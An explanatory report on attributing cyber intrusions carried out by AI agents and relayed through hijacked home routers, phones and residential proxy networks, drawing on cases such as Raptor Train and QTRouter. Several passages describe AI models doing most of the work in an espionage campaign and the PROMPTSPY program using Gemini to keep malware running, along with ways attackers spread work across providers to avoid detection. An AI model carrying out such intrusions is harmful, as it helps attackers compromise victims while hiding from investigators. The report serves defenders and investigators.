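# Attributing AI-run cyber operations that pass through consumer devices

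## What does it mean to say who is behind a cyber operation?

In computer security, attribution means working out who is behind an intrusion or attack. Security companies, police forces and intelligence agencies all do this work, and their findings limit how anyone can respond. A network administrator who wants to stop an attack needs to know which machine to block. A prosecutor needs a person to charge, and a government that wants to impose sanctions needs another government to blame. An investigation can identify one of these without identifying the others.

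Two developments have made attribution harder. Attackers can now hand much of an intrusion to AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out steps themselves by using tools in a loop. They can also send their traffic through hijacked home routers, phones and other people's computers, so the victim sees only the address of an uninvolved household.

### Four levels of attribution

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, describes an invented case that helps separate the possible answers. Someone takes remote control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a hacker in Greece, has broken into her machine and is using it to control the Defense Department computer. He is a Chinese citizen but belongs to a Russian crime group.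 The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey that some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble. Neither man mentioned hacking.

Lin distinguishes three things an investigator might find: a machine, the person who started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. That party may be a gang, a company, a military unit or a government. Because the evidence against an organisation differs from the evidence against a state, it helps to separate the two and count four levels: machine, operator, organisation and responsible state.

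To identify the machine behind an operation, investigators start with the log of the attacked computer, which records Karen's IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. They look up which internet provider holds that address and subpoena the provider for the subscriber's name. This can fail, because providers may keep these records only briefly or put many customers behind one shared address. If investigators get the name, they can use a search warrant to obtain Karen's computer, where they may find malicious software that regularly contacts an address in Greece. This takes them one step back along the path, and each further computer requires the same work, often under another country's laws.

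The operator is the person or team that directs the operation. Finding the Greek computer does not identify its user, since someone could have stolen George's login. Lin compares this to a road death, where the fact that John Doe's car killed a pedestrian doesn't prove that he was driving. In the example, the missing clue comes from an intelligence agency that has secretly infiltrated a Chinese hacker forum, where George asked about security at the San Francisco facility eight days before the attack.

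George may have acted alone or, at the organisation level, for the crime group. At the state level, Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece (George worked from there), China (he is a citizen) or Russia (Sergey is friends with Ivan), and no amount of technical evidence would settle which. The choice depends on what a government counts as responsibility, which is a matter of law and policy as much as of fact.

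Real cases have the same structure of operator, organisation and state. US prosecutors have charged two men, Zhang Yu and Xu Zewei, over Hafnium, a hacking campaign that compromised thousands of computers worldwide. As Greig (2026) reports in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, Zhang directs the company Shanghai Firetech, and prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of State Security and its Shanghai bureau ordered the hacking. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him in April 2026. Zhang is still at large.

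### Kinds of evidence

Investigations usually begin with indicators of compromise, which are technical signs of an intrusion such as an IP address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Rid and Buchanan (2014) point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attackers reuse servers and domains to save money and effort. An address used in two break-ins can therefore link them, but it doesn't by itself identify who carried out either one.

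Malicious software can also help identify who is behind an operation, and the rarer it is, the more it helps. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying program called Duqu. Almost nobody else had that code, so researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote both. A tool that thousands of hackers use provides almost no evidence of who is behind an attack.

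People also leave traces of their working hours and language. A 2014 US indictment of five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, described hacking infrastructure that the operators switched off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in step with business hours in Shanghai. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program, including "careto" ("face" or "mask"), its makers' name for one of the two main modules. The researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use such words. Rid and Buchanan concede that both kinds of trace are easy to fake. Investigators use them to support a case that already rests on other evidence.

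The choice of targets also narrows the list of suspects. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a commercial rival, and documents on military strategy suggest an intelligence service. The targets don't identify the attacker, but they are hard to disguise because an attacker who wants particular files has to take them.

Names are easier to find in payment and registration records. Internet providers hold customers' payment details, and whoever registers a domain has to enter a name, a phone number and an email address. The entries may be false, but a repeated misspelling can still link one registration to another. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to trace a hacker's online handle, "cpyy", to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", and the researcher used its pictures of buildings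 and military hats to locate the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. People are often identified through ordinary mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used to ask for technical help, and that request included an email address containing his real name.

Investigators can also draw on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and monitoring devices placed in an adversary's networks, and human intelligence, which comes from spies, informants and ordinary interviews. Lin gives the example of a spy in a foreign leader's office who reports that the leadership ordered an intrusion. Combined with the technical evidence, such a report could well be conclusive about the state's responsibility, which malicious software hardly ever is.

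The best-known public case combined most of these. In 2013 the security company Mandiant identified a group it called APT1 as a unit of the Chinese army. According to Lin, large volumes of the traffic came from address blocks belonging to Shanghai internet providers, and most of the remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. The victims' industries matched those that China had marked as strategic. The army's Unit 61398 had a similar mission in the same part of the city, and a memo described a special fibre-optic line that the state telephone company had provided to the unit. Mandiant could not establish the operators' real names with any certainty, but it still identified the organisation and the state, so investigators do not have to work through the four levels in order.

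The combined strength of such clues depends on whether they are independent. Lin compares them to several radars that each report a faint target in the same place. The radars are unlikely to all be wrong, provided that no single fault can affect them all. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain group is responsible, then finds three clues, each three times as likely to appear if the group did it as if it did not. If the clues are independent, the odds that the group is responsible rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a 75% chance. If all three come from a single public toolkit, they count as one clue, and the odds rise only to 3:9, a 25% chance.

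### The Q Model

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a judgement that analysts build up in layers and hold with varying confidence, whereas a common view at the time was that it was a technical puzzle investigators either solved or failed to solve. Their Q Model has three layers. The technical layer covers how the intrusion worked, including the way in, the software and the servers. At the operational layer, analysts work out what kind of operation it was by weighing rival explanations, using the technical findings, other intelligence and the political situation. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials decide who is responsible and why it matters, and they are supposed to challenge the conclusions of the lower layers before accepting them.

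The layers describe the work of an investigation, and Lin's levels describe its results. Work can start on any layer; an intelligence agency, for example, may learn of an operation from an intercepted call before any technical sign appears. But conclusions tend to be less certain at higher layers. Files and logs can show how an intruder got in, while the motive is a hypothesis, and judging political responsibility involves even more assumption.

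Attribution depends partly on what Rid and Buchanan call aperture, the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against US government networks that came to light in 1998. Military analysts even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and with such sources they attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude from this that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty.

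Their optimism depends heavily on attackers making mistakes, a weakness they partly acknowledge. The most convincing published evidence they found came from operators who made mistakes or did not think about the traces they were leaving, and they expected adversaries to keep making mistakes "reliably". But they also expected attackers to learn from the mistakes that investigators publicise. If attackers can buy or automate their way out of the usual mistakes, the argument is much weaker.

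### Confidence levels

Attribution can be more or less certain, so a public attribution (an official or company statement naming who is behind an operation) often includes a confidence level, normally low, moderate or high. In the US guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that the judgement is based on high-quality information or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

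*Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence agencies, distinguishes confidence from probability. It prescribes a scale of phrases for probability: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst could think it very likely that a ministry ordered an intrusion and yet have low confidence in that judgement, because it depends on one untested informant. The rules forbid putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers confuse them.

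Experts do not use confidence terms uniformly. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, found that most intelligence organisations shared the three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria for choosing between them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Only some also considered how many assumptions the judgement needed, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Private companies publish many of the best-known attributions, and the directive does not bind them. So "high confidence" from two bodies may rest on different amounts of evidence, and the phrase means little unless the reader also knows which level of attribution it covers. Mandiant, for example, was highly confident about the army unit and far less sure of the names.

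### The chain in an AI-run operation

Now suppose George stops typing and installs an agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and instructions. He tells it what he wants from the computer in San Francisco. Many such frameworks are public and used by unrelated people. The framework sends a description of the task to a language model, which returns a next step, such as a scan for weak points. The framework runs the scan, sends the result to the model, and gets another step. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes this cycle of planning, choosing a tool, acting and evaluating, which lets an agent string together dozens of actions without human input.

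The traffic to the victim travels through a covert network, a set of hijacked or rented devices that relay it. Karen's computer might be one of them. The last device in the chain is the exit node, and the victim sees its address but not the other devices or the operator behind it.

The chain therefore runs from operator to framework to relay devices to victim, and usually doesn't pass through the model. If George uses a model that a company runs on its own servers, that company (the AI provider) can log his requests but may never see Karen's computer, while the victim sees Karen's computer but may not know that a model is involved. In a variant that Csernatoni and Pawlak mention, the Russian state group APT28 spied on Ukrainian targets with a tool that sent its queries to an openly available model through the hosting platform Hugging Face. George could also download an open-weight model,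 one whose files anyone can copy and run, and keep it on his own hardware, in which case no provider would have a record of his requests.

| Link | Evidence that arises there | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Payments, registrations, reused names, working hours, conversations with superiors | Banks, hosting companies, police, intelligence agencies |
| Agent framework | Instructions, stored memory, logs of each step | Whoever seizes or breaks into the machine that runs it |
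| Model | Requests, account details, times of use | The AI provider; only the operator, if the model runs on private hardware |
| Relay devices | Connection records, the software that hijacked the device | Device owners, internet providers, anyone who infiltrates the network |
| Victim | Exit node's address, commands, malicious files, the choice of target | The victim and its investigators |

Lin noted in 2016 that the perpetrator could be a program that someone had set to run autonomously, but treated this as a side issue. It no longer is, since AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign run with Anthropic's model Claude. An agent's activity need not follow its operator's working hours, and its code comments need not be in its operator's language. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their behaviour so much that any technical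 signature will be harder to establish and will not last long. They also warn that attackers can split an operation across several models and companies so that no single observer sees enough of it to recognise it. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that thousands of agents may act for one person with no outward sign of whose they are, and that machine-generated false signals may mislead investigators.

This mainly affects the evidence that a person leaves by doing the work personally. George still wants particular files and still has to get servers and devices from somewhere, and if Ivan did give an order, people in Moscow may have talked about it. The agents may also leave records that an intrusion typed by hand would not, in the framework's memory and in the provider's logs. But relaying traffic through devices in people's homes weakens the first clue an investigator normally has, the address. How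 well anyone could identify George therefore depends on which links in the chain investigators have used to solve past cases, and which of those links disappear when agents do the work and the traffic passes through Karen's house.

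## How do home routers and phones hide an attacker?

Investigators follow an IP address back towards the attacker and use it to link break-ins that share it, and covert networks interfere with both.

### The route of one connection

Suppose George wants his AI agents to reach the computer in San Francisco through a covert network. The agent framework runs on a server he controls and connects first to an entry node, typically a virtual private server, which is a share of a machine rented from a hosting company. The entry node passes the traffic through one or more traversal nodes, often old routers in people's homes. The last device, the exit node, connects to the target. It is usually in the same region as the target, so George's traffic might come out of a home a few streets from the Defense Department's building. Most covert networks have this basic layout, according to *Defending against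 China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies.

Each relay handles only the addresses of the devices directly before and after it in the chain. Karen's router is the exit node, so it exchanges traffic with the victim and the previous relay, and never receives George's address.

George may never touch the servers behind the relays. Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant* reports Mandiant's finding that the administrators of Chinese networks manage their nodes from servers in China, and that attackers log in through rented servers in China or Hong Kong. Some networks use only rented servers, some use only hijacked devices, and some use both.

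The LapDogs network uses hacked routers as relays. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, attributes it to a group it labels UAT-7810, which builds the network for other groups to use. UAT-7810 breaks into Ruckus wireless routers whose owners have not installed security updates. The group's main program can forward web and other traffic, pass commands from the control server to other infected devices, and delete itself and its traces if it detects a suspicious connection. The router keeps working normally, so its owner has little reason to check it. In *LapDogs*, Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, put the network at over 1,000 devices.

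### What each party can record

The victim's server can log the exit node's address and the time of the connection. To trace the attack further, an investigator needs the address of the relay before the exit node, which a home router seldom keeps. The router's log mostly covers system messages and the phones and televisions that joined the home network. Edwards (2024) warns in *Routers and modems*, a chapter of a manual for investigators, that these logs are generally small and that cheap models may record less. When the router loses power, it also loses its table of the addresses it has sent data to.

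OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, keeps its log in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory where new entries overwrite the oldest ones, according to OpenWrt's *Logging messages*. A restart erases the log, according to a reply in the user forum thread *Logd default store in 19.07*. The evidence therefore doesn't last for any standard period. Karen's log might go back weeks if her router records few events, or a few minutes if she has just unplugged it because the internet was slow.

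In 2025 six agencies from five English-speaking countries used NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications* to ask manufacturers for network devices that record logins with the source address, changes to settings and attempts to clear the log, and that copy these records to another machine in near real time. The guidance is meant for organisations' networks and doesn't oblige anyone to change the routers that households buy. Investigators have a better chance of tracing the attacker if they reach a relay while the attacker is still using it, because the device has to hold the previous relay's address in memory to send replies back.

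The customer records at Karen's internet provider lead only to her. To find the relay before her router, the provider would need flow records, which list the addresses that exchanged traffic and when. The NCSC and its partners suggest that the organisations most at risk use such data to find further nodes upstream.

How long providers keep even the customer record depends on the country. An EU directive of 2006 required them to keep communications data for between six months and two years, until the EU's Court of Justice annulled it on 8 April 2014 (Agence Europe, *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework on retention of personal*). Member states have since had differing national rules or none at all, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). In late 2025 the Danish government drafted a proposal for retention of six months to a year. The providers'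 association EuroISPA objects in *Reworking data protection and data retention* (2026) that the court's rulings forbid such blanket storage. Another EPRS briefing (2026) described the prospects of a new EU law as uncertain. An attacker with relays in four countries therefore has a fair chance that one of them requires no records.

Attackers are also harder to trace when many households share an address. Providers are short of the older, more common kind of IP address, so many of them, especially mobile networks, put many customers behind one. They can tell the customers apart by the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another. If the victim's log lacks the port, or its timestamps are slightly off, the provider may be unable to pick out the right customer. heise online's *Data Retention* reports that the coalition agreement of Germany's governing parties calls for providers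 to store address assignments for several months, with port numbers where identification requires them. The devices in Karen's home also share one address, so outsiders can't tell a hijacked television from her laptop.

### The odds of a full trace

Suppose George's traffic crosses three relays, and investigators have a 0.3 probability of obtaining each relay's log in time, independently of the others. They need all three logs, so the full trace succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7% of the time. If the probability for each log were 0.5, the trace would still succeed only 12.5% of the time. Three is a realistic number of relays, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a network manager the Chinese group APT27 built with AI help had a fixed maximum of three hops.

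The 0.3 is invented, and independence is a doubtful assumption. If all three relays are the same model of router and it logs nothing, the chance of a successful trace is close to zero. If one hosting company owns two of them, a single warrant may cover both. Repeated connections also help investigators. If George's agents connected twenty times over separate routes, and each route had an independent 2.7% chance of being traced, the chance of at least one successful trace would be 42%. In practice, many of the traces would fail for the same reason, so the true figure is lower.

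Investigators who can see inside the network's control server don't have to trace the chain. The server has to keep track of its nodes and send them instructions, and it may also show who logs in to use them. A 10% chance of seeing inside it is almost four times the 2.7% chance of a full trace. Getting that access is difficult because a Western search warrant has no force over a server in China. Even with access, investigators may identify the company that runs the network but not the customer who attacked the victim.

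### Shared networks and vanishing indicators

An address can link two break-ins only if the attacker keeps it for a while and nobody else uses it. Covert networks have undermined both conditions.

On 23 April 2026 sixteen agencies from ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, published the advisory on China-linked groups that describes the route above. The NCSC believes that the majority of these groups now use covert networks, whereas they used to buy their own servers, and that several groups may be using the same network. The groups use the networks at every stage of an attack, from scanning for weak points to stealing data, and also to research victims without being traced. The agencies have evidence that Chinese information security companies build and maintain the networks, as with Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Some networks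 also have legitimate customers, so even a confirmed relay address may have sent innocent traffic on the same day. The advisory is a summary for defenders and doesn't give the number of groups or networks behind the word "majority", but three German and four American agencies would be unlikely to sign it if their own evidence contradicted it.

Like China-linked groups, Russian military intelligence has used home and small-office routers for hacking, and in April 2026 the FBI erased malicious software from those routers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

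Mandiant described the effect on investigators in a May 2024 report that used the phrase "IOC extinction" (IOC stands for indicator of compromise). Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) explains it as indicators disappearing as quickly as defenders discover them. According to Computer Weekly's *ORBs*, an address in the networks that Mandiant followed could stay in use for as little as 31 days, and the Chinese contractors who run the networks seemed to compete on how much of their equipment they could replace each month. The Mandiant analyst Michael Raggi compared the networks to a maze whose entrance and exit disappear every 60 to 90 days.

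Raggi also said that analysts, who used to be able to tie an address to one group, can now say only that a group was using a certain network at a certain time. Other groups may have been sending traffic out of that network through the same addresses.

Blocklists, which tell a firewall to refuse known bad addresses, fail for the same reasons. By the time an address is listed, the attacker has often moved on, and the firewall blocks the household that still uses it. GreyNoise, which runs decoy sensors across the internet, measured this turnover in its study *Invisible Army*. Over 90 days, its sensors recorded 4 billion sessions, and 39% of the addresses behind them appeared to belong to home connections. The sensors saw 78% of those home addresses no more than twice.

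In GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army*, the longer version, a check against a second company's data confirmed only 42% of the supposed home addresses as residential, or 62% counting hijacked customer equipment. The other 38% were servers or scanners that the first method had misclassified. GreyNoise also found that only 0.1% of the home sessions carried an actual attack, against 1.0% of those from hosting companies, so attackers seem to use home connections mainly for reconnaissance. Much of the traffic came from home PCs infected with worms, which spread without an operator choosing targets. The study is therefore good evidence that address lists go stale, but much weaker evidence about how spies behave.

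Mandiant advises tracking the network itself, as analysts track a hacking group, by the kinds of router it infects and the habits of whoever maintains it. Wong and Welu (2026), in *Confetti Magic*, tried this on the LapDogs network. Cisco Talos had published four of the network's server addresses in July 2026, and the servers' control ports closed over the summer. Wong and Welu guessed that the operators would change addresses but not habits. They searched for a filename from one of the old servers and in late September found one new server with the same file. Text files and scripts that the operators had left in publicly readable folders then led the researchers from server to server, until they had six new ones.

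This is a good result against a network designed to prevent it, though it depended on carelessness at the network's own servers. Wong and Welu also conclude that the builder of LapDogs is likely a contractor for the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security or for the army, but the support for this is much weaker. Their main evidence is a Jiangsu hosting company that held the address range of two servers and has its office within 5 km of the ministry's branch. Hosting companies rent servers to strangers, and in a large city many companies are within 5 km of a government office. The files alone are enough to identify machines, but not the organisation behind them.

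### Residential proxies

An attacker can get a home internet address without a state contractor, because residential proxy services sell access to anyone, including companies that collect data from websites. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the network company Infoblox, contrast these services with commercial VPNs and Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' addresses. A website's owner can tell that a visitor from Tor is hiding, though not who it is. The owner takes a visitor using a residential proxy for an ordinary household. Websites can sometimes detect a proxy by timing, because the exit device answers the first network handshake itself, while the encryption handshake has to travel on to the customer's machine and back. A proxy company can defeat this test by making the exit device answer more slowly.

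A proxy company must get its code onto a television to use it as an exit node. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that some devices, such as streaming boxes, are sold with the code already installed. Others get it when the owner downloads an app without knowing that its maker has built in the proxy company's software kit. Some apps openly offer money for "unused bandwidth", though people who accept have little idea what will pass through their connection. Phones are a large part of the supply in some places. A study of Japan cited in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) found that most of the proxy hosts there were mobile devices.

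The company that controls the devices is often not the one that sells access to them. NetNut, one of the largest networks, let resellers offer its connections under their own names, and Google has high confidence that many popular brands were NetNut under another label. IPIDEA, another large network, had 13 brands, according to *The Light Is Blinking Red* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. An investigator who gets the network's customer list may therefore find only the reseller's name and have to start again with the reseller.

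Authorities and companies have gone after several of these networks since 2024.

| Network | Action | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | US Justice Department dismantled it, May 2024 | 19 million addresses in 190 countries |
| AnyProxy and 5Socks | US prosecutors indicted the operators, 2025 | Over 7,000 proxies |
| IPIDEA | Google and partners disrupted it, January 2026 | 9 to 11 million active proxies a day |
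| NetNut, also called Popa | Google, the FBI and others disrupted it, July 2026 | At least 2 million devices |

The network sizes are not comparable. The 911 S5 figure counts IP addresses, and one device can have many over the years. GreyNoise gives the range for IPIDEA, while The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026) reports that IPIDEA itself advertised 6.1 million daily updated addresses. Google calls its NetNut figure an estimate and says such networks are extremely hard to measure.

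The number of attackers on each network matters more for attribution than the number of devices. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January 2026 Google saw more than 550 threat groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using IPIDEA's exit nodes. In one week of June, Google counted 316 threat clusters (sets of activity that analysts track as probably the work of one group) on suspected NetNut exit nodes. An investigator who knew only that an intrusion had come through NetNut that week, and who thought each cluster equally likely, would put the chance that any given cluster was responsible at about 0.3%.

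Takedowns have not shut down the proxy market. After IPIDEA lost its devices, Google saw proxy companies that had suffered such losses buy capacity from competitors and continue as resellers. Google says it cut NetNut's pool by millions of devices, and it expects proxy companies to keep adapting in this way.

Proxy connections can also let a stranger into the home network behind the exit node. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* describes how criminals tunnelled through IPIDEA's proxies into the home networks of people with TV boxes and infected other devices there to build Kimwolf, a huge botnet for flooding websites with traffic. One household device can therefore serve a proxy company, several of its customers and an unrelated criminal at once, so malicious software that a forensic examiner finds on it may have nothing to do with the intrusion under investigation.

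### Relaying for an agent and running one

In all these cases the household device only forwards traffic. Karen's router would hold no trace of George's agents or their model beyond the connections. A hijacked device can also do part of the agent's work, which leaves different evidence.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET first identified, lets its operator control a phone remotely. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, one module reads the layout of the screen through Android's accessibility interface, which exists to support aids such as screen readers. It sends the layout to Google's commercial model Gemini, with a fixed instruction and a goal. Gemini returns an action and a position on the screen, and the program performs the tap or swipe. In the first use that researchers found, PROMPTSPY used Gemini to work out how to pin the program in the list of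 recent apps so that it would stay running. Because the goal is separate from the fixed instruction, Google's analysts think the makers designed the program for other tasks too.

PROMPTSPY runs on the victim's own phone, though the model still runs elsewhere. The program observes the phone, asks the model what to do and carries out the answer, so an examiner who extracts it can recover the instruction to the model, the built-in credentials and the address of a control server. An examiner of a relay can recover, at best, the addresses of the devices it connects to directly. PROMPTSPY's operator can replace the Gemini keys and the servers remotely, which limits how long the recovered keys and addresses stay useful, and Google has disabled the assets behind the program.

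A home router has far too little memory for a capable language model, but a program that only sends requests to a model elsewhere can be small. Routers are still awkward to write software for. Cisco Talos found a test program among the LapDogs builder's files, written for a type of processor common in routers, which did little more than open a port, start a process and print "Hello World!". If an attacker did run an agent framework on Karen's router, the AI provider would receive the requests from her address and would have the same trouble as the victim working out who sent them.

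## How were the operators of these networks identified?

Investigators would usually fail to trace George's connection back through three relays. But they have identified the operators of several covert networks, mostly by studying the parts that change slowly, such as the control servers, the login page and the accounts that pay for them.

Several groups may share a network, so identifying its builder does not identify the tenant, the group that used it in a particular intrusion. Investigators have to identify the two separately, often with different evidence.

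US authorities disrupted five networks between December 2023 and August 2026 and said in public whom they held responsible.

| Network | Active from | Disrupted | Size | Builder | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | February 2022 or earlier | December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | Not named | Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | September 2024 | Over 200,000 devices | Integrity Technology Group, Beijing | The same company |
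| QScan and QTRouter | 2018 or earlier | August 2026 | Thousands of devices in over 130 countries | Nanjing Xinjiuwei | Chinese state bodies, but not for each intrusion |
| Moobot | 2022 or earlier, under Russian control | January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Unnamed criminals | Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | May 2024 | 19 million addresses | YunHe Wang (alleged) | Customers, not named |

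### The KV botnet

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of five countries described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that was breaking into US critical infrastructure. The group hid behind hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the US network company Lumen, discovered the KV botnet, a set of infected devices under common control that the group was using. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the botnet had been active since at least February 2022, about 22 months before the FBI disrupted it.

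The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* lists three sources that helped the bureau find the infected routers: tips from companies, reports from victims and data collected from the botnet. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models whose makers no longer fixed security flaws. Restarting a router removed the malicious software, but the owners didn't know it was there.

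The FBI asked the court for permission to send the routers one of the botnet's own commands. An infected router would reply with the addresses it used to reach other routers in the network and the control servers above it, while a clean router would ignore the command. This method doesn't depend on logs, because the software has to keep its current contacts to work. The replies identify only machines, so the FBI still needed other evidence to say who controlled them.

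The public evidence for China's role is much thinner than the evidence about the routers. The FBI agent cites Microsoft's report and the governments' joint advisory, then states that the botnet was "one form of infrastructure used by Volt Typhoon" without explaining how the bureau knew. The agent didn't need to explain this, because a search warrant requires probable cause that a crime was committed, and infecting the routers was a crime whoever did it.

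In this case, analysts grouped a series of break-ins under the name Volt Typhoon before they found routers that the group used. They attributed the activity to a state, but the agent named no company, military unit or person, and other groups may have used the same routers.

### Raptor Train

Black Lotus Labs identified a far larger network, Raptor Train, in July 2023, three years after its operators set it up. The FBI disrupted it 14 months later. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company, developed and controlled the network, which consisted of routers, cameras, video recorders and storage drives.

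The company sold the network as a product. Customers logged in to an online application, picked infected devices and gave them commands from a menu, using a tool called "vulnerability-arsenal". The application prominently displayed the name KRLab, one of the company's main public brands.

A brand name is easy to copy, so it would be weak evidence alone. In an advisory published the same day, the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies added that the company managed the botnet from addresses belonging to the Beijing network of China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company. The same addresses had also connected to other servers that the attackers used in break-ins at US organisations. The FBI contacted several victims and found that the methods and servers matched those of Flax Typhoon, a group that Microsoft had already described as Chinese state hackers who mainly targeted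 Taiwan.

The China Unicom addresses were much better evidence than an exit node's address because they belonged to whoever ran the network, who had used them both to manage the botnet and to carry out intrusions. The Justice Department reported the FBI's conclusion that Integrity Technology Group had built the botnet and carried out the intrusions known as Flax Typhoon. Investigators found the brand in the customer application, the addresses on the control servers and the methods in the victims' networks, so a single mistake or planted clue could hardly explain all three.

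The conclusion doesn't cover every intrusion through Raptor Train. The company sold access to the network, so a customer could have carried out a break-in that used quite different methods.

### QScan and QTRouter

On 26 August 2026 the US government seized the domains behind two linked products, QScan and QTRouter. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber unit), attributes both products to hackers who call themselves QTFY and work for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. Some of the hackers are former members of the Chinese army.

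QScan searched the internet for weak points. One server sent tasks to machines that the group rented outside China, and another collected the results. The system had more than 200 ready-made exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break in), and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. The group also used QScan to find household devices, which it hijacked and added to QTRouter.

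Customers of the covert network QTRouter received a router with modified OpenWrt software, which logged in to a central control panel called the "Proxy Node Management System". In the panel, customers could see the available relays and chain several together. The relays included hijacked devices, rented servers and a commercial VPN service.

#### What stayed the same

QTFY changed the addresses of its scanning machines about once a month. But it had written the domain names of its central servers into the software of both products, so every scanning machine and customer's router had to keep contacting the same names. One of QTRouter's login domains had been in use since November 2022.

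These hard-coded domains made the network easy to shut down. *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, both platforms stopped working once it controlled the domains, which they needed for logins and communication. The domains also stayed the same when the relays changed, so researchers who could observe connections to the login domain could see where the administrators connected from.

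Lumen could do this because it carries a large share of international internet traffic. Its researcher Damon Rouse told The Hacker News that he had tracked the group for more than 18 months, and Lumen had worked with the FBI for about a year of that time. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* reports that, over several months, administrators logged in to the control panel from addresses that two Chinese telephone companies had assigned to Nanjing. Lumen warns that such records cannot establish where a person really is, and it wrote only that the supplier "may" come from Nanjing.

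The VPN subscription also helped identify the operators. QTFY bought an expensive subscription to Fastlink, one of the services that Chinese users call "airports" and use to get past the national firewall. This was simpler than hijacking and maintaining thousands more devices, and it hid the attackers from their victims by mixing their traffic with that of ordinary customers watching videos. But QTFY used only a small selection of Fastlink's exit servers, and those servers had recognisable names. Lumen could link the attack traffic to QTFY's control panel because it saw the same servers connecting both to sensitive targets and to the panel, in between the logins from Nanjing.

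#### From Nanjing to a company

The FBI had other evidence pointing to the company, QTFY. A Gmail account called "qtfy100" received a complaint from a US national security facility in November 2019 and another from a healthcare organisation, about an attack, in August 2020. Hosting companies normally forward such complaints to whoever rents the server involved, so QTFY had probably rented these servers under its own name. The FBI, NSA and CNMF also list a domain that appeared in January 2022 and consists of the company's name. The group had registered one of its domains until 2032, which suggests it didn't expect to abandon it soon.

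According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, investigators traced the addresses in a 2019 attempt on NASA to locations and email addresses in China. The FBI therefore had useful clues from the group's early years, but QTFY operated for about eight years before anyone took its network down. A domain named "qtproxy" dates from July 2017, before the company existed. Old mistakes like these help investigators but don't necessarily lead to quick attribution.

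#### Who used it

The Justice Department says that QTFY's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and the army. The FBI, NSA and CNMF name two of the ministry's units as business partners, one of which had also hired i-Soon, a contractor whose internal files leaked in 2024. The agencies also have technical evidence from user-agent strings. A user-agent string is a line of text describing the program that connects to a website. Distinctive strings from Chinese addresses indicated that QTFY's own staff and government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan had logged in to QTRouter.

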